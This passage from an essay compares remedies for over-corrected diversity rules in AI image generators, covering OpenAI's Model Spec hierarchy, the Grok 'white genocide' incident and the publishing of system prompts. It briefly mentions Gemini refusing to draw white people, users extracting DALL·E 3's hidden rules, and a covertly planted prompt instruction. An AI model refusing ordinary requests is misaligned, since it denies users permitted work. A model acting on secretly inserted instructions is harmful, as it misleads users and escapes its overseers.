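Some invented numbers show how much the last two regimes differ for the soldier. Suppose the fixed correction gets every such request wrong, a share c of the users complain, and the company revises its rule after k complaints. The expected number of wrong pictures before the revision is

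k / c

With k = 50 and c = 1%, that is 5,000 pictures. If the new exception catches 90% of later requests, then out of 100,000 requests, about 5,000 + 0.1 × 95,000 = 14,500 get a wrong picture first. With overrides alone, all 100,000 get a wrong picture first, and 1,000 users get a replacement. A context-conditioned default that caught 90% from the start would produce 10,000 wrong pictures.

In the first weeks, the company's own testing matters more than any of these remedies. A tester who tries the soldier prompt before launch can catch the problem before users generate the 5,000 pictures it would take to collect 50 complaints.

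### Where a diversity rule would rank

OpenAI has already worked out a public system for deciding which instruction prevails when several apply. Its Model Spec, first released in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

- Root rules come only from the Spec itself, and nobody can change them in a conversation.
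- System rules come from OpenAI, and developers and users can't set them aside.
- Developer instructions come from whoever builds an app on the model.
- User instructions come from the person making the request.
- Guidelines are the weakest defaults, which context alone can set aside.

OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

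OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines a default as the model's "best guess" at how to behave when the user or developer hasn't stated a preference. A request for "a doctor" is one such case. Some defaults are at the user level, and only an explicit instruction changes them. Implicit signals can also override guidelines. For example, if a user wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

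Suppose OpenAI wrote a rule to vary the people in pictures whenever the request doesn't name a race. The table shows what would happen at three levels if a model applied the hierarchy literally.

| Level of the diversity rule | What can set it aside | "An old white man", if the rule conflicts with it | "A German soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Only OpenAI | Varied people | Varied soldiers |
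| User | Explicit instructions | An old white man | Varied soldiers, because the user named no race |
| Guideline | Explicit instructions or context | An old white man | Soldiers who look like those who served |

The guideline level looks best for the soldier but is riskier for the doctor. A user's history counts as context, so a model that remembered several requests for white doctors might stop varying the doctors it shows that user. OpenAI puts truthfulness and objectivity at the user level because it doesn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version of the spec keeps these stronger defaults. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it.

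OpenAI could avoid the dilemma by stating in the rule when it applies. A user-level rule to vary people "when neither the request nor the facts settle who they are" would never apply to the soldier but would apply consistently to the doctor. The Oversight Board recommended this kind of rule revision for "shaheed".

In the Spec, OpenAI also tells models to follow the intent behind instructions as well as the letter, and to set aside an instruction they suspect is a mistake. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A capable model might therefore draw the soldier correctly at any of the three levels.

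The 2026 text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against both ways of misjudging a request. A model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in cases that nobody foresaw, as happened with the varied soldiers. A model that "privately decides" what someone wants replaces the user's judgment with its own, as a system would if it assumed that every doctor in a request from Norway should be white. According to Mowshowitz, several new pages also tell models to use a person's history without overgeneralizing from it or overriding details of the request.

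OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution combined with case law. The Spec includes short examples that pair a good response with a bad one, usually on a hard prompt near a boundary. These resemble published precedents, except that OpenAI can write them before anything goes wrong. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example about the German soldier would have that weakness, since everybody agrees on the answer. A prompt for Vikings would make a better example, because the right answer is a proportion.

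Even a well-written Spec doesn't determine what a product draws. OpenAI states that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and that its models don't yet fully follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests built from the Spec to measure how closely models follow it. A diversity rule in the Spec would still need a separate test on finished pictures, because an image model can fail to follow a good prompt.

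### Publishing the instructions

Publication is a separate remedy from an exception. A company can publish a bad rule or keep a good exception secret.

For a few hours on May 14, 2025, a hidden instruction made the chatbot Grok keep bringing up "white genocide", a claim about violence against white people in South Africa, in its replies on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson.

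Grok's maker, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its reply bot, made at about 3:15 that morning. The change was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't disclose its wording or its author. The fault resembles DALL·E 2's stick figure with the caption "BLACK MALE", because in both cases an added instruction showed up in output where it didn't belong. The motives differed, since OpenAI had openly adopted its rule to reduce stereotypes, while xAI said the change to Grok violated its policies.

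Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists xAI's planned remedies. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks on employees' edits, because whoever made the unauthorized change had bypassed the existing review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to catch problems that its automated systems missed. xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

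Users noticed the May fault within hours from Grok's answers alone. A public prompt would mainly have helped them diagnose it, by letting them compare the new text with the old and see which sentence was responsible. Even that depends on the company posting the prompt that is in use. An employee who can bypass the internal review might also leave the public copy unchanged.

Publishing Grok's prompts did not prevent the next failure either. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI later reversed changes to the prompts after the chatbot gave racist responses. Outsiders can spot a dangerous sentence in a public prompt, but they can't predict all its effects, and they may not look until after the damage is done.

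Conitzer and Leben argue in general for making instructions public, because this lets other people find shortcomings and lets companies show one another that they are taking precautions, which reduces the pressure to drop them for the sake of speed. They accept that secrecy can make sense for rules against helping with crimes, because the exact wording may help someone evade them. That concern hardly applies to a diversity rule, since someone who learns how a generator varies the doctors it depicts can, at worst, get less varied images of doctors.

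Secret rules also tend to leak. Users extracted DALL·E 3's rules within weeks, and Willison remarks that leaked system prompts are usually better documentation than the official kind. If developers published their rules, outsiders would at least not have to guess whether a leaked copy is genuine and current.

OpenAI now keeps a dated public record of many changes. In its release notes, for example, it reported reordering the Spec's levels of authority in September 2025. It also reported that in January 2026 it cut one model's thinking time more than it intended, then restored the setting on February 4. OpenAI kept no such record when it deleted ChatGPT's diversity rule without explanation.

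In the Spec, OpenAI also promises further transparency when it changes its models' behavior "in significant ways" in products such as ChatGPT, including changes made through system messages. A new diversity rule for every picture of a person would seem to qualify, but OpenAI decides what counts as significant.

### Gemini with its rules in public

If Google had published a plain-English rule for Gemini's pictures on February 1, 2024, a reader could have noticed that it made no exception for history and tested it in a minute by requesting a medieval king. Publishing the target distribution would have helped even more with "a German woman", the request that started the dispute, because nobody outside Google could tell whether a set with no white women was due to chance, a bad target or a fault. A public policy helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature", as OpenAI puts it.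 Without one, outsiders had to guess whether Gemini's refusals to draw white people were intended.

Showing each user the rewritten prompt would have exposed different problems. A user who saw the words "South Asian" beside a picture of a German soldier would have known where the mistake came from and could have deleted those words. Similarly, X puts notices on officials' posts, so readers learn about a decision where it affects them.

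However, if Google had trained the rule into a separate rewriting model, as Solana's sources describe, a published system prompt might not have revealed it. To disclose it, Google would have had to publish its diversity policy, a sample of the training examples and the results of tests on both open and historical prompts. If the growing caution that Raghavan described came from training, it wouldn't have appeared in a system prompt either.

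Google over-corrected even though information about other companies' tools was already public. The Adobe customer's complaint about Firefly and the first copies of ChatGPT's diversity rule were months old when Gemini began generating images of people. If Solana's sources are right, Google went ahead with the release even after Gemini's team was warned directly.
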